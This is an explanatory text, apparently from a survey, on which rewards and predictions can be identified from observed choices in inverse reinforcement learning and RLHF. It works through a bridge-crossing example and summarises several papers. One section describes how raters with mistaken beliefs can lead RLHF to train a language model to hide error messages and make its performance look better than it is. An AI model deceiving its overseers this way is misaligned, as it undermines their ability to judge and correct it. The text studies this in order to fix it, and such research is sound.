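Some predictions don't depend on which explanation is right. If the man at the bridge knows that he has a 0.5 chance of crossing safely, his choices fit either a prize of 10, or a prize of 16 and a dislike of 3 for the crossing. Both explanations predict the same response to a toll on the road or a bonus for getting across. In general, if two rewards differ only by potential shaping, adding the same known payment to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they predict the same response. Their predictions can differ when the dynamics change, such as when engineers repair the bridge.

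Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021) develop this idea in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They show how to check whether the data determine a particular prediction even though they don't determine the rewards. In each of their examples, which include firms entering and leaving a market and farmers deciding how to use land, the data determine some predictions but not others.

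When the analyst is wrong about a person's beliefs, fewer predictions are reliable. If the man gives himself a 0.25 chance and the analyst assumes 0.5, the analyst will still predict the effect of the toll correctly, because the toll depends on what the man does. But the analyst will overestimate the effect of the bonus, which depends on an outcome the man thinks is less likely than the analyst assumes. In a longer sequence of choices, even predictions about a toll can be wrong, because how much a later toll affects his earlier choices depends on how likely he thinks he is to reach it.

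When the compatible explanations disagree, an analyst can choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best alternative. Suppose they know only that the man's belief is between 0.25 and 0.5, so the prize is worth between 10 and 20. The council can either build him a perfectly safe bridge or improve the road until it is worth 11. The bridge would leave him at most 1 worse off than the road, while the road could leave him 9 worse off than the bridge, so this rule favours the bridge.

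Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose this rule for reward learning in general:

choose x to minimise max_R L(R, x)

where R ranges over all the reward functions that fit the evidence and L is the loss from choosing x if R is the true one. They tested it on a simulated driver who likes some objects on a three-lane road more than others. The task was to estimate how much more the driver would enjoy always steering right than always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. Six pieces of evidence about the driver's tastes left a range from −0.62 to 1.02.

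The rule picks the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits, as most methods do, could give an error of 1.64. The analyst also learns from the range how uncertain the answer is. Here the range includes zero, so the evidence didn't settle which way the driver would rather steer. The 0.82 limit holds only if the true reward is in the set. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the man at the bridge knows his real chances may exclude his true reward before applying the rule.

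Observers can sometimes also rule out some behaviour without knowing what an agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system with a known goal but an unknown model of the world. They assume only that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it.

One example is a system that chooses between two treatments. In its data, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure, and among these the first treatment always works and the second works half the time. Doctors want to use the system for patients who take another drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. There are no data on how the treatments would work for the other 60 percent of patients once they take this drug. The system's estimated success rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent for the first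 treatment, and from 20 to 80 percent for the second. These ranges overlap, so the system could estimate a higher success rate for either treatment.

If 90 percent of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, the ranges would be 90 to 100 percent and 45 to 55 percent, and an observer could be sure the system wouldn't choose the second treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that when such a comparison fails to rule out an action, some model of the world fits all the observations and makes that action the best choice. The result doesn't cover people like the misinformed commuter, who is wrong about a train that is already running.

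### Raters who misjudge a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater's answers depend on what the rater thinks a response will do. Suppose a rater compares two computer programs written by a language model, and values a working program at 3. The first program hides its error messages, so the rater thinks it is 90 percent likely to work, when the real figure is 50 percent. The second displays a warning, so the rater thinks it is 60 percent likely to work, when the real figure is 80 percent. At β = 1, the rater prefers the first program 71 percent of the time. The standard reward model therefore gives the first program a reward 0.9 higher than the second, and further training on that reward teaches the language model to hide errors.

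Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when raters see only part of what a system does, training can produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is or puts too much effort into making a good impression.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the raters believe. An analyst who knows that the raters put the two programs' chances of working at 90 and 60 percent can divide the log-odds of their choice, 0.9, by the difference of 0.3 and find that a working program is worth 3. Using the real chances, the analyst then finds that the second program is better by 0.9.

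This correction can fail badly if the belief model is wrong. An analyst who thinks the rater's estimates were 80 and 60 percent will value a working program at 4.5 and still rank the two programs correctly. But one who thinks they were 55 and 60 percent will get −18 and conclude that the rater wants programs that don't work. Some values can't be inferred even if the analyst knows exactly what the raters believe. For example, if raters assume that all programs are equally secure, the analyst can't tell from their choices how much they care about security.

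Lang and Forré analyse when this kind of ambiguity remains. They also show that a belief model can be sufficient without being exact if it is flexible enough to "cover" the rater's true beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to process a response as the rater would, though this proposal is preliminary.

Raters may also have to judge an action before they can see how it turns out. Suppose the man at the bridge compares two short clips. In one, a robot walks to the near end of the bridge and stops, and in the other it walks a little way along the road. Nothing valuable happens in either clip. If he thinks the robot has a 0.25 chance of crossing and the prize is worth 20, he expects the first clip to lead to a reward of 5 and the second to a reward of 4, so he chooses the first 73 percent of the time. A model that counts only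 the rewards within each clip will assign value to standing beside the bridge itself, and a robot trained on that reward might go there and stay.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) assumes that people judge a clip by its "bootstrapped return", the reward within the clip plus the reward they expect afterwards. The method fits the expected reward separately, so that part can account for false beliefs without distorting the reward function. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, for a broad class of preferences, this recovers a reward function that matches people's goals even if their beliefs are wrong. An earlier model, which scores each action by how much better it is than the person's usual behaviour, requires correct beliefs to do this. The new method also works if people count only the rewards within a clip.

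In the bridge example, clips that show the whole journey would reveal the value of the prize, because the man would no longer have to guess what happens next. If every clip stopped at the near end of the bridge, his choices would still fit two explanations equally well: a prize of 20 with a 0.25 chance of getting it, or a prize of 10 with a 0.5 chance.
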